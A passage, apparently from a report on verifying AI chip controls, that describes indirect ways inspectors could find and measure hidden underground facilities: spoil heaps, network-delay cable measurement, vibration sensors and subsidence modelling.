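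Excavated rock can still be useful evidence alongside chip records, because the two are independent. If the records showed that 100,000 chips had disappeared in one country, inspectors could concentrate on unexplained digging there. A whistleblower's report could narrow the search further, and old images of the rock heap might then show when the digging began and roughly how much rock came out.

### Measuring a hall from outside

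American researchers have tried to estimate the size of underground facilities without entering them or relying on spoil. Champion, Dahlke and colleagues worked on three sources of information in *Indirect Measurement of Underground Facility Expansion/Extent*, a two-year project for the US Department of Energy.

The time a computer takes to answer a message can reveal the length of the cable connecting it. In a laboratory test, researchers sent about half a million echo requests through network cables of different lengths and measured the delay to within 42.4 nanoseconds. A signal travels about 8.5 metres in that time, there and back, so the delay gives the cable's length to within about 4.2 metres. The method requires a computer inside the facility that answers messages from outside.

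The team also used vibration sensors on the surface to study signals from a machine underground at the Nevada nuclear test site. The method that comes closest to measuring the excavation itself uses subsidence, the slight sinking of the ground above a tunnel. Champion and colleagues wrote software that takes a map of the sinking and estimates which tunnel could have caused it. In tests on simulated data, the estimates were worse for deeper or narrower tunnels. The researchers started from a formula for tunnels in clay, and strong rock usually sinks much less, so a deep cavern in granite would be particularly hard to estimate. They found that information from other sources improved the estimates, and an intact heap of excavated rock could supply some of that information.

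Vibration sensors have to be near the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore call geophysical sensing "a confirmation tool, not a search tool". Inspectors would need some other evidence, possibly a fresh heap of excavated rock, to decide where to put the sensors.
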